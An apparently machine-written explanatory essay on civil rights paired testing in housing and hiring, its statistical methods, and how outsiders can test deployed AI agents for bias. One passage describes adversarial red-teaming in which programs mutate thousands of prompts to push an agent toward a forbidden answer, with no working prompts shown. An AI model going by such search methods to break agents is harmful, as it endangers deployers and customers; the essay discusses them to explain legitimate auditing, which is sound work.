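# Outside testers and deployed AI agents: what civil rights testing shows about legitimate audits

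## What testers do and what it means to test an AI agent

Civil rights testing checks whether a business treats people equally. A tester poses as an ordinary renter, job seeker or shopper, makes a request and writes down what happens. Fair housing groups in the United States have worked this way since the 1960s, and the federal government and academic researchers also use the method. As businesses turn to AI systems to talk with the public, outside groups have begun to test those systems, often without asking the companies that run them. How far civil rights testing can justify this newer practice depends first on what the testers do.

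In the early 1990s, the Justice Department sent two similar couples, one white and one Black, to pose as renters at the Magnolia Apartments in Los Angeles, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Use of Housing Bias Testers Seen as Powerful Yet Controversial Tool*. Each couple asked for a two-bedroom apartment. The staff greeted the white couple and showed them one, but hours later told the Black couple that nothing would be available for months. Within a year of the government's complaint, the landlords agreed to a $100,000 settlement.

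The Black couple's visit alone would have shown very little, since apartments do fill up. Comparing it with the white couple's visit made it evidence. This is a matched-pair test, or paired test, in which two testers who are alike in every relevant respect but one make the same request, and somebody compares their treatment. The Department of Justice's *Fair Housing Testing Program* defines testers as people who pose as prospective renters, borrowers or patrons, with no real intention of becoming one, to gather information. The pretense is essential because a rental agent who knows that the government is watching will show everyone the apartment.

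### From segregated buses to polite refusals

Testing grew partly out of lawsuits against segregated buses. On April 26, 1956, a Black Memphis resident named Evers sat at the front of a city bus. The driver told him that the law required him to move because of his color, and two police officers then told him to go to the back, get off or be arrested. He got off and sued. The trial court dismissed the case because Evers had ridden a Memphis bus only once and had done so in order to sue. In *Evers v. Dwyer* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court revived it, holding that his purpose in boarding "is not significant."

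Evers could test alone because Tennessee had written the rule into a statute and the driver stated it to him. A landlord who wants no Black tenants will rarely say so, but activists already had a tool for that problem, paired testing. Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, trace it to the Committee on Civil Rights in East Manhattan, a New York group that worked with social scientists and tested restaurants as early as 1950. In 1953 and 1954 the committee tested real estate brokers. A Black tester or couple asked a broker for a given type of apartment, and a white tester followed with identical specifications. The committee found discrimination at 22 of the 27 firms it visited.

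At that point no law forbade what the committee had found. New York City's ban on discrimination in private housing, the first in the country, took effect in 1958, and two years later the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights organization, used testers to help enforce it. A Black family had been told that a Brooklyn apartment was no longer available. Over the next five days, white callers were told it was still available, while callers who identified themselves as Black were told it had been rented. Testing spread quickly after the Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed racial discrimination in housing nationwide and let private groups sue.

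The real estate industry saw early that testing could expose discrimination. Wisconsin's open housing law of 1965 made it an offense to pose as a home-seeker to collect evidence of discrimination. *Prove It!* (Freiberg, 2019), an essay by a longtime organizer of tests, says the state's realtors had lobbied hard for the ban. In *United States v. State of Wisconsin* (1975), the federal District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin struck down the ban as it applied to housing, on the ground that it made discrimination "difficult or impossible" for home-seekers to determine. Wisconsin had not disputed this point, so the judge did not have to weigh evidence for it.

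*Understanding the Federal Fair Housing Testing Program* (AJJCS, 2023) describes how a rental agent at the Kendall House Apartments near Miami nodded and smiled at a young Black man in 1995, then told him that no apartments were free. White home-seekers were invited to look at apartments. Former employees later disclosed that the owner had agents mark Black applicants' forms by coloring in the letters O and P in the words "Rental Application", which no applicant could have worked out alone.

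Polite discrimination can also be subtler than a false no. In tests that *Newsday*, a Long Island newspaper, published in 2019, a real estate agent warned a white tester about gang killings in Brentwood, a mostly minority community, but told a Black tester that people there "are the nicest people." Freiberg, who advised the newspaper, recounts the episode. Each tester heard what sounded like friendly local advice, and no one could see that the agent was steering buyers by race without comparing the two conversations.

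The federal government was slow to adopt the method. Oh and Yinger note that as late as 1978 housing officials hesitated because some people regarded testing as harassment, and the *Los Angeles Times* described a long-standing fear that courts would reject test evidence as entrapment. The Supreme Court ruled in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982) that testers themselves could sue, but the Justice Department did not set up its own testing program until 1991. By February 2025 the department had resolved 111 cases with its testers' evidence and recovered more than $15.3 million. Private groups also continue to test, some with federal grants. *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (Glover, 2026) reports that a judge protected those grants from a government overhaul in August 2026. Freiberg and Squires report in *Changing Contexts and New Directions for the Use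 of Testing* that many landlords who violate the law in the New York region now tailor their practices to avoid detection.

### What an AI agent is, and who answers for it

A deployed AI agent is an AI system in live use that talks with the public or acts for a business, such as a leasing assistant that answers renters' messages or a shopping agent that compares prices and places orders. The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer is the business that puts it in front of the public. One company can be both, but a landlord may also buy a leasing assistant from a software firm that built it on a third company's language model. A renter who messages that assistant cannot tell whether the landlord's settings, the software firm's instructions or the model's training produced the reply. An outside party, meaning a tester whom neither the developer nor the deployer employs or hires,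 usually cannot tell either.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, breaks accountability into three powers of a "forum," which might be a regulator, a group of citizens or a manager. The forum can request information about an actor's conduct, discuss that information with the actor, and impose a sanction. Kun argues that neither market pressure nor law is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable. An unannounced test solves part of this problem because it produces information without the company's cooperation. It does not produce a discussion or a sanction, and before anyone can impose a sanction, they must determine whether the developer or the deployer is at fault.

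### Paired tests, algorithm audits, red teams and hired auditors

The word "audit" invites confusion. In the 1970s government economists used it for experiments in which testers measured housing discrimination, and these had nothing to do with checking a firm's accounts. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed to carry the housing method over to online platforms. They began with SABRE, the American Airlines booking system, whose display rules favored the airline's own flights, and argued that an algorithm can satisfy its users and still be rigged in ways that no single search would reveal. They set out five designs:

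- In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself. Companies guard their code as a trade secret, and even published code may reveal little without the data it runs on.
- In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask real users what a platform showed them, or collect their results with permission. Nobody assigns the users to groups at random, so it is hard to establish what caused any difference.
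- In a scraping audit, a script sends a platform repeated queries and records the results, without behaving as a user would. A journalist counted Netflix's 76,897 micro-genres of film this way.
- In a sock puppet audit, computer programs impersonate users, usually through false accounts.
- In a crowdsourced or collaborative audit, paid or volunteer humans play the part that the programs would have played.

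Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced design, largely because they read American hacking law in 2014 as creating a legal risk when a program posed as a user but not when a person did. The sock puppet audit most closely resembles the paired test. A note in the *Columbia Law Review*, *Testing the Limits of the First Amendment*, gives two examples. In one, researchers set up false profiles and found that Google showed the male ones an ad for well-paid jobs more often than the female ones. In the other, researchers sent rental requests from twenty invented profiles to about 6,400 hosts on Airbnb, the home-rental platform, and hosts were 16% less likely to accept the profiles with names more common among African Americans. The Google experiment tested an algorithm, but the Airbnb experiment tested human hosts, so it belongs with the older correspondence tests, in which invented applicants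 write to landlords or employers.

Early housing researchers also wanted to know how common discrimination was across a market and cared little about any individual landlord, whereas someone who audits a search engine is investigating one company. Sandvig and colleagues therefore compared algorithm audits to investigative reporting or a prosecutor's inquiry, and expected organized corporate opposition. The comparison fits AI agents well. If hundreds of landlords use the same leasing assistant with the same settings, one fault can recur at every building, and a few conversations may be evidence about all of them.

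Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system fails. The red-teamer does not need to work with a comparison partner or pose as a plausible customer. A single failure counts as a finding, which the developer can use to repair the system. Companies often employ red teams, but outsiders also do the same work uninvited.

In a commissioned audit, the company hires the auditor. This is closer to what accountants mean by an audit. The auditor may see internal records and interview staff, but the client agrees to the scope and often controls what becomes public. Companies submit to such scrutiny when they have a reason to. For example, Kun says makers of networking equipment bring their products to an industry-funded laboratory because customers will not buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that works with only some devices. According to Kun, AI companies face no comparable pressure.

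Whether the company consented to a test is separate from what the tester typed. A landlord can hire mystery shoppers to ask its own chatbot everyday questions, and a stranger can attack the same chatbot without permission. It helps to know whether an objection to an uninvited test concerns the lack of consent, the kind of input, or both.

### From an ordinary request to an adversarial probe

A civil rights tester uses ordinary-request tests, which ask only what a real customer or user might plausibly ask, while a red-teamer uses adversarial probes, which are inputs chosen because they are likely to make the system fail. Many real tests of AI agents fall somewhere between the two.

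Several states forbid landlords to turn tenants away for using a housing voucher, a federal subsidy toward the rent. Since October 2025, testers trained by the Housing Rights Initiative, a New York nonprofit, have phoned offices of Greystar, the country's largest apartment landlord, as prospective tenants, according to The Real Deal's *Greystar accused of violating fair housing laws* (2026). The group alleges that Greystar refuses vouchers, and *Greystar faces 114 housing voucher discrimination complaints* (Han, 2026) places the alleged refusals in six states and Washington, D.C. Testers in Illinois have put the same ordinary question about vouchers to a leasing chatbot. This test may not require a matched pair, because where the law forbids a landlord to refuse vouchers, a flat "we don't take them" is evidence on its own.

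Suppose a researcher opens an account as a fourteen-year-old and asks a chatbot how to lose weight fast. Every tester lies about who is asking, so the test's place on the scale depends on the conversation. Teenagers do ask about diets, and a first question in a teenager's words is an ordinary request. If the researcher rephrases after each refusal, invents a school project as an excuse, and publishes the one bad answer out of forty, the test moves some way toward the adversarial end. It is hard to say how far, because real teenagers also persist and make excuses. Settling that would take evidence about how teenagers actually talk to chatbots, which the persona alone does not provide.

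In the most intensive tests, a program writes thousands of prompts, keeps those that bring the agent closest to a forbidden answer, alters them and tries again. The prompt that finally works may contain strings of characters that no customer would type. Sending more requests also makes a failure more likely, even without this kind of search. If an agent fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent requests produce at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, a customer who asks once will almost never see a failure, but a thousand requests will produce at least one about 63% of the time, and five thousand more than 99% of the time. A program that builds on its near misses finds a failure sooner. If testers report that they got an agent to misbehave but don't give the number of attempts, customers learn very little about the treatment they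 can expect.

Such a search can still be worth running. A thief who wants tenants' bank details from a leasing assistant will also try thousands of prompts, and needs only one to work. Red teaming shows whether a determined person can break the agent, while ordinary requests show how it treats the people it serves. A tester who finds a fault by long search misleads readers by reporting it as if customers had been running into it all along.

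Companies raise two objections to outside tests. The first is entrapment, the claim that the tester provoked a fault the agent would not have shown to a real customer. The second is extraction, the claim that the tester is using the test to take something of value, such as a settlement, personal data or a copy of the model's abilities.

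## How matched pairs measure unequal treatment

A company can also dispute a test's result. Suppose a rental agent offers an apartment to a white tester at ten o'clock and tells a Black tester at noon that nothing is available. The reason may be race, or someone else may have leased the apartment at eleven. Testers therefore keep the two visits as similar as they can and repeat the test often enough to estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance.

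### From an advertisement to a comparison

The U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has run a national paired-testing study about once a decade since the late 1970s. *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* (Ross, 2002) describes how the third one worked. Each week the Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, received the real estate sections of the Sunday newspapers from every city in the study. Its staff drew a random sample of advertisements and sent them one at a time to a local fair housing group. If the local groups had picked the targets, they might have picked landlords they already suspected, and the results would have been weak evidence about the rest of the market.

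A white caller then phoned ahead to check the details of the home. The researchers gave both testers a job, a family and an income to match the price. They avoided jobs that might get special treatment from landlords, such as police work. The local coordinator chose a white tester and a minority tester of the same sex and similar age, and the instructions from Washington specified which of them made contact first. The order has to vary from test to test, because if the white tester always went first, any apartment rented between the two visits would look like discrimination. Rental visits took place one to six hours apart.

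Each tester filled in a standard form within an hour of leaving, without hearing about the other's visit. Someone else compared the two forms later. In a few randomly chosen tests, the tester also had to write a full narrative, but learned this only after the visit. Reviewers also checked the files, and HUD's *Raw Data Codebook*, a key to the records of one such study, includes codes for tests that failed review because a tester broke the protocol, made up all or part of the visit, or was identified as a tester.

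No match is perfect, because testers of the same age and sex still differ in education, manner and experience of looking for a home. Ross reports that earlier research found no good evidence that such differences affected treatment in housing tests, but mixed evidence in tests of employers. Testers must also approach the business in a way that looks normal. Many mortgage brokers get most of their customers through referrals, so they would notice a sudden run of strangers.

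Paired tests also miss the unequal effects of a rule that a business applies to everyone. Suppose a landlord demands a credit score that few Black renters in the city have. Both testers hear the same demand, so their forms show equal treatment. US law can still treat such a rule as discrimination if it puts a minority group at a disadvantage without a business need, but proving this takes other evidence.

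### Gross and net measures

Suppose that 200 pairs of testers ask about apartments, with these results:

| | Staff served the Black tester | Staff did not serve the Black tester |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff served the white tester** | 120 pairs | 40 pairs |
| **Staff did not serve the white tester** | 20 pairs | 20 pairs |

The gross measure is the share of pairs in which staff served only the white tester, which is 40 of 200, or 20%. The net measure subtracts the share in which staff served only the Black tester (20 of 200, or 10%), leaving 10%. It also equals the difference between the share of white testers served (160 of 200, or 80%) and the share of Black testers served (140 of 200, or 70%).

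The gross measure almost certainly overstates the rate of discrimination, because chance can account for some of those 40 pairs. In a city where nobody discriminates, each tester might still have only an 80% chance of success, because agents are sometimes out and apartments are sometimes already rented. If the two testers' outcomes are independent, only the white tester would succeed in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of pairs, so the gross measure would be 16%. Only the Black tester would succeed in another 16%, so the net measure would be zero.

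The net measure assumes that whenever the Black tester did better, it was by chance. But Ross points out that an agent may decline to show a white tester a home in a minority neighborhood because the tester is white. The net measure subtracts such cases as if they were chance, and so understates discrimination. One remedy is to send three testers, two white and one Black. Race cannot explain a difference between the two white testers, so their results measure chance directly. If one white tester did better than the other in, say, 8% of tests, the researchers would subtract 8 points from the gross 20%, for an estimate of 12%.

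A net gap of 10% could itself be luck. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired data, ignores the 140 pairs in which both testers got the same result. If race made no difference, each of the other 60 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.7

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in 20 and a value of 6.7 or higher about one time in 100. Twenty pairs with the same proportions would give a statistic of 0.67, which chance could easily produce.

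The choice of measure can change which group appears worse off. Ross reports that in HUD's 1989 study, the gross measure for whether an advertised rental was available was 17.2% in tests with Black and white testers and 15.5% in tests with Hispanic and white testers. The net figures were 5.5% and 8.4%, respectively.

### HUD's 2012 study

In *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, Turner, Santos and colleagues (2013) gave more weight to the net measure than earlier HUD studies had, because 25 years of analysis had suggested that gross measures include a lot of random differences in treatment. Their teams ran more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas, each pairing a white tester with a Black, Hispanic or Asian one. Both testers presented themselves as clearly able to afford the home.

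Outright refusals were rare. Minority renters got appointments about as often as white renters did, and nearly everyone who visited heard of at least one available unit. The gaps appeared in how many homes the agents mentioned and showed:

| Minority testers compared with white testers | Fewer homes mentioned | Fewer homes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Black renters | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Hispanic renters | 12.5% | 7.5% |
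| Asian renters | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Black homebuyers | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Asian homebuyers | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| Hispanic homebuyers | no significant gap | no significant gap |

In about half of the rental visits, the agent told one tester about more units than the other. Much of this variation was random, and the difference left after the net measure removed it was small. Agents mentioned one fewer unit to Black renters than to white renters for every five visits. There was also very little steering on average. Agents recommended homes to white buyers in neighborhoods where the white share was less than two percentage points higher than in those they recommended to Black and Asian buyers. This small national average is compatible with *Newsday*'s finding that individual agents steered buyers on Long Island.

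The researchers could check whether agents treated white testers better because those testers were more skilled. Coders judged each tester's race from the name and a recording of the voice, and other coders also used a photograph. Agents showed fewer rental units to minority testers whom the coders could readily identify as minorities than to those they took for white. It is hard to see why differences in skill would produce this pattern.

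The figures probably understate discrimination, because the tests ended before anyone applied, had a credit check or negotiated a lease, and the testers were better qualified than many real renters. Turner and colleagues cite earlier research in which testers with weaker finances met more discrimination.

### Testing employers with invented résumés

Live testers are harder to match in a job interview, where the employer is judging the person. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, point out that the testers know what the study is about. In one project, their training began with an introduction to employment discrimination. They also don't need the job, so they are free to behave in ways that confirm what they expect. Because researchers can afford only a few pairs, one badly matched pair can determine the result.

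*Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) tabulates three hiring studies that illustrate that last worry. In Denver, one pair of testers applied to 53 employers, of whom ten hired only the Black tester and none hired only the white one. Another pair there applied to 18 employers, of whom five hired only the white tester and none hired only the Black one. Employers in one city are very unlikely to have been so divided, so the testers themselves probably differed.

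Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore ran a correspondence test, sending employers résumés from fictitious applicants. They picked distinctively white and distinctively Black first names from Massachusetts birth certificates and dropped those that people in Chicago did not recognize as such. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually sending two stronger and two weaker résumés to each. They randomly chose one stronger and one weaker résumé to carry Black-sounding names, so the same résumé sometimes went out under a Black-sounding name and sometimes under a white-sounding one.

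The researchers sent 4,870 résumés. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names (about one in ten) and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names (about one in fifteen). Employers favored the applicants with white-sounding names in 111 advertisements (8.4%) and those with Black-sounding names in 46 (3.5%), a net gap of 4.9 points. These counts give a McNemar statistic of about 27.

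The remaining 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, but that is weak evidence against discrimination. Most advertisements in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data produced no callbacks for anyone, and an employer who turns everyone away gives no sign of whom they would have preferred. Among the 220 advertisements that produced at least one callback, employers favored white applicants in half. The same problem affects the live-tester studies in Chicago and Denver, where about 86% of employers treated the testers equally but most of those had hired neither. Heckman cited that equal share when he wrote that "only a zealot can see evidence in these data of pervasive discrimination." The same table covers 241 tests in Washington, D.C. At least one tester got the job in 100 of them: both did in 40, only the white tester in 46, and only the Black tester in 14. The gap between 46 and 14 is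 far beyond chance. In Chicago, only the white tester was hired in 19 tests and only the Black tester in 9, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Denver leans the other way, at 7 to 12, so the three cities together give a mixed picture.

Paper applicants have their own drawbacks. They can show who gets a callback but not who gets the job, and some employers may not notice a name or connect it with race. They also raise an ethical question, because employers spend time on people who don't exist. Still, the design is cheap and easy to control. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues applied it to AI models that rate job applicants in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*.

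### When unseen traits vary more in one group

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised an objection that applies even when the two résumés are identical. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, sets it out as follows. Suppose an employer calls back every applicant whose overall quality seems to clear a bar, *c*. The résumé shows quality *x*, which the researchers have made equal for both groups. Other traits, such as reliability, do not appear on it. These unseen traits average zero in both groups, but they vary more in one, and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. If they follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the share of applicants who clear the bar is

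pass rate = 1 − Φ((*c* − *x*)/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*. Heckman graphed the problem with variances of 1 and 2.25, which correspond to σ = 1 and σ = 1.5. With those values:

| | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé one unit below the bar (*c* − *x* = 1) | 16% | 25% |
| Résumé one unit above the bar (*c* − *x* = −1) | 84% | 75% |

An applicant with a weak résumé meets the employer's standard only if their unseen traits are very good, and very good traits are more common in the group with the wider spread. An applicant with a strong résumé falls short only if their unseen traits are very bad, which is also more common in that group. The study therefore finds a gap of nine points even though the employer applies the same standard to two groups that are equal on average. Which group the gap favors depends on how strong the researchers made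 the résumés, and Heckman complains that researchers rarely report this.

The same arithmetic can hide real discrimination. Suppose the employer raises the bar by half a unit for the group with the wider spread, so that *c* − *x* is 1.5. That group's pass rate falls from 25% to 16%, the same as the other group's, and the study finds no gap.

How much this objection matters depends on what a test is for. Neumark follows Heckman and Siegelman in holding that a gap is not discrimination if it arises only because unobserved traits vary more in one group than in the other, and regards such a gap as largely an artifact of the study. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, take the lawyer's view that an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race has treated people unequally, whatever the motive. That view seems right for résumé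 tests, because the employer cannot see the unobserved traits and only the name separates the two applicants. Employers who guess that one group varies more and act on the guess are still judging applicants by race. The objection remains serious for economists who want to know whether employers hold Black applicants to a higher standard, or what would happen with better résumés. It is also more serious for live tests, because an interviewer sees traits that the researchers failed to match, so a gap can appear even if no one considered race.

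Housing tests are less exposed to this problem because HUD's testers claimed finances well above what a landlord would require, and the effect shrinks as applicants get further from the requirement. Three units above it, the pass rates are 99.9% and 97.7%.

Neumark's correction relies on sending out résumés of varying quality. Where unseen traits vary more, a better résumé makes less difference, because more of the outcome depends on traits the résumé doesn't show. In the table above, two extra units of résumé quality lift the pass rate from 16% to 84% in one group, but only from 25% to 75% in the other. A statistical model that lets the spread of unseen traits differ between groups can use those two responses to estimate the ratio of the spreads, which here is 1.5. The estimate of discrimination is any gap that remains after adjusting for that ratio.

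The method assumes that employers set a bar that applicants must clear, that unseen traits follow a normal curve, and that a given qualification adds the same amount to an applicant's perceived quality in both groups. The last assumption is the weakest. If employers discount a Black applicant's honors or experience, a better résumé will do less for Black applicants, as it would if their unseen traits varied more, and the method will count the discount as a wider spread. Neumark offers a partial check, which is that if only the spread differs, every qualification should lose the same proportion of its effect for Black applicants. A study in which experience counted almost fully for them and honors hardly at all would fail this check. Neumark concedes that the check is not decisive, since it would not detect an employer who discounted every qualification equally, but thinks such equal discounting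 is unlikely when a study varies many qualifications.

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, stronger résumés raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones. They concluded that Black applicants gain less from better credentials. Neumark points out that a wider spread of unseen traits among Black applicants would produce the same pattern. It would not explain the overall gap, though, at least in the simple formula. Callback rates near or below 10% imply that these résumés fell well below employers' standard for a callback. A wider spread would lift more applicants above that standard, so Black-sounding names should have drawn more callbacks, but they drew fewer. Real callbacks also depend on who else applied, and Neumark warns that it may be impossible to establish whether a study's résumés were strong or weak for their market,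 but the correction does not require that information.

### One business or a whole market

The 200 pairs in the worked example could come from testing 200 landlords once each or one landlord 200 times. In the first case, the net gap of 10% is an estimate for the market and doesn't show that any particular landlord discriminated. If the net measure's assumption holds, about 20 of the 40 landlords who served only the white tester did so by chance, and nobody can tell which 20.

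Turner and colleagues distinguish research testing from enforcement testing. Researchers sample many businesses at random, follow a rigid script and record answers they can tally. Enforcement testers go where they suspect a problem, test the same business repeatedly, adapt to what happens and write detailed accounts. They may need only a few tests, because if race made no difference, six pairs of testers who were treated differently would all go against the Black tester only once in 64 tries. They may need even fewer if a real estate agent reveals the reason, as one in HUD's study did by telling a white tester to avoid South Albuquerque because it had "too many Hispanics."

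Kline and colleagues measured both the average gap in how employers treated Black and white applicants and how much that gap varied between companies. They applied for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers, aiming for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and eight applications per job. In total, they sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 jobs. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. This 2.1-point gap varied a good deal across companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The fifth of companies with the worst gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

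The researchers then tried to identify which companies discriminated. Testing 108 companies at once is bound to produce some false alarms, so they used a method that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged companies to 5%. It flagged 23 companies for discriminating against Black applicants, of which about one is likely to be innocent. Kline and colleagues were unsure whether such statistics could win a lawsuit without other evidence, but thought regulators could use them to decide which companies to investigate.

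The results on sex show how an average across employers can hide unequal treatment. Employers as a whole contacted men and women equally often, but some favored men and others favored women, so the gap varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

A market average can also misrepresent what people experience. Heckman objects that tests measure discrimination at the average firm, whereas the level of discrimination in a market depends on the marginal firm, roughly the last one that minority workers must turn to for a job. Workers who know which employers to avoid can go elsewhere, while testers apply at random. But Ross notes that a homebuyer turned away by one lender may find another and still lose the house. Heckman's objection limits what tests can show about a labor market, but it doesn't excuse a company whose own results show that it treats equal applicants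 unequally, since the company is responsible for how it treats the people who do apply.

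## Matched-pair tests of AI agents

An AI leasing assistant removes several of the problems that make human testers hard to match. To test whether the assistant treats renters differently by race, a tester can use a script to send it the same question about the same apartment from two new accounts, changing only the name. HUD's testers visited hours apart, so someone could rent the apartment in between, but the script can send both messages within seconds. It also saves both replies in full, so nobody has to fill in a form from memory. The tester can repeat the exchange hundreds of times, which a human rental agent would soon notice. The personal differences that probably distorted the Denver hiring tests also disappear, because the assistant receives only what the messages and accounts contain.

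### Is bias easier to measure in an algorithm?

*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) builds on these advantages to argue that disparate impact, the US legal doctrine on neutral rules with unequal effects, suits algorithms better than people. Many scholars believe instead that opaque algorithms defeat the doctrine. An algorithm applies the same criteria to every applicant, while a manager's judgment varies with mood and fatigue. An investigator can also rerun the algorithm with one input altered. Finally, Kim and Eisler call an algorithm "flat", meaning that it is a single process with defined inputs and outputs, whereas a manager's decision mixes explicit criteria, habit, office culture and prejudice.

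Uniform decisions matter because plaintiffs must identify the particular practice that harmed them. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women suing on behalf of 1.5 million employees failed to do this because thousands of managers had each used their own discretion. In 2025, by contrast, a federal court described the software company Workday's AI system for screening job applicants as a "unified policy" and gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action. Kim and Eisler also argue that an AI model's opacity doesn't rule out a claim, because the doctrine was written to judge outcomes and nobody can see inside a manager's head either.

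This is persuasive for anyone who can run the algorithm on a large set of applicants and compare the results by group, which an outsider usually can't do. Kim and Eisler concede that rejected applicants see only their own result and often don't know that an algorithm was involved, or which of several determined the outcome. The plaintiff in the Workday case applied for more than 100 jobs and got none of them, with one rejection arriving in under an hour. That looks suspicious, but it doesn't show how applicants from other groups fared. Kim and Eisler therefore want courts to accept tests with invented profiles, employers and landlords to report outcomes by group, and regulators to have a right to aggregate results.

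Invented profiles would fill only part of the gap, because paired tests of an agent, like paired tests of a landlord, miss the unequal effects of a rule that applies to everyone. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a model that deletes names and pronouns before rating anyone. It would pass every name-swapping test but could still put one group at a disadvantage. To detect that, a tester needs either profiles that reflect real differences between the groups or the operator's own records.

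### What an outsider cannot hold constant

Consistency and flatness describe a model on a researcher's computer better than a product in use. For one thing, language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can draw different replies. Kim and Eisler respond, fairly, that the replies come from a fixed distribution, so the averages stay stable, but a single pair still proves little. If an assistant helps 90% of renters regardless of name, then in 9% of pairs (0.9 × 0.1) it will, by chance, help the other tester but not the one with the Black-sounding name.

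The distribution also changes when the product does, and companies update their systems without announcing it. If a tester sends all the white-sounding names on Monday and all the Black-sounding names on Thursday, an update on Wednesday can look like bias. Sending both halves of each pair together solves this, but a result from March may still be a poor guide to the product in June.

Memory can also interfere with a matched-pair test, because an assistant that keeps a record of earlier chats may answer the second question in light of the first. Testers can open a new account for each conversation or clear the history, but then they are testing how the agent treats new users. A shopping agent may treat someone whose purchases it has followed for a year quite differently.

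Several companies' software may also sit between the customer and the model. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the ordinary chat website and the API, the direct connection that software firms use to build on a model. They switched off personalization, opened a fresh browser for every trial and sent each question to all the systems within seconds of each other. Across seven systems and nine sets of questions, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

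On questions designed to reveal social bias, two models swapped ranks between the API and the website. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 92.8% through the API and 90.8% on the website, while GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91.5% and 93.9%. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the website's behavior by adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions, but the average gap in accuracy, counting differences in either direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. They could not confirm that both channels ran the same version of a model, so they can't say what caused the gap. Whatever the cause, a result that a tester gets from the underlying model may not hold for the product built on it.

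Finally, much of what an agent does happens after the chat ends. A leasing assistant may pass a summary to a human manager, who then decides whom to call. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, simulated a similar process in hiring with small language models. They took 250 invented résumés, gave each one white, Black, Asian and Hispanic names in turn, and had five models summarize them. By a standard measure, the summaries were almost equally good for all groups. But another model, acting as the hiring manager, chose white applicants for interviews about 5% more often than Black or Hispanic ones when it read summaries by one of the five, Llama-2-7B. Most of the bias disappeared when Llama-2-7B wrote the summaries without seeing names. Two renters could also receive equally polite replies from an assistant that describes them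 differently to the landlord. An outside tester would have to follow the process beyond the chat to detect this, for example by recording who gets a call back.

### Tests of models and tests of products

Most correspondence tests of AI have tested only the underlying model, because it is easy to access. Gaebler and colleagues took the files of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including résumés and transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each file, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and similar details. Eight language models from 2023 and 2024 then rated the applicants from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men and minority applicants moderately higher than white ones. As far as the researchers knew, the district did not use AI to rate applicants, so the study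 tested what such a tool might do.

Other audits have found the opposite. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) notes that researchers using the same basic design, in which a model judges one application at a time, have reported both favoritism toward minority applicants and penalties against them. In its own experiments on hiring, lending and medical triage, the choice of test design changed the results about as much as the applicants' race and gender did, which suggests one reason for the conflicting findings. A single such study therefore can't prove that "AI" in general favors or penalizes a group, because its result comes from one model, one task and one way of asking.

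In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how a model behaves when it acts as a person, which matters for agents that run errands for a user whose background they know. They had GPT-5.4 play invented people in everyday situations and choose between two reasonable actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. Each group, defined by race, gender identity or political views, had 20 personas. From 804 combinations of an activity and a trait, the researchers collected 506 in which the groups' choices differed by a statistically significant margin. In one, only 25% of the very conservative personas completed the census online, while all the other personas did.

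Alexander and colleagues say they were searching for bias and did not estimate how common it is, so the 506 cases do not mean that agents are biased in 63% of everyday situations. When a scenario showed no difference, the program could write a new one, up to three times. With four tries at the 5% level, chance alone could produce a "finding" in as many as 19% of combinations, or about 150 of the 804. But chance can't explain most of the cases. When the researchers reran 306 of them on two other models, the groups' choices fell in the same order more than 92% of the time.

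They also asked 500 people to say which of two cases more urgently needed review, and collected 8,010 choices. Participants sometimes accepted a difference because it matched a stereotype they held. One accepted that female personas would set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door, while another objected that this made women look fearful. Public judgment can help testers decide where to look, but people may overlook biases they share.

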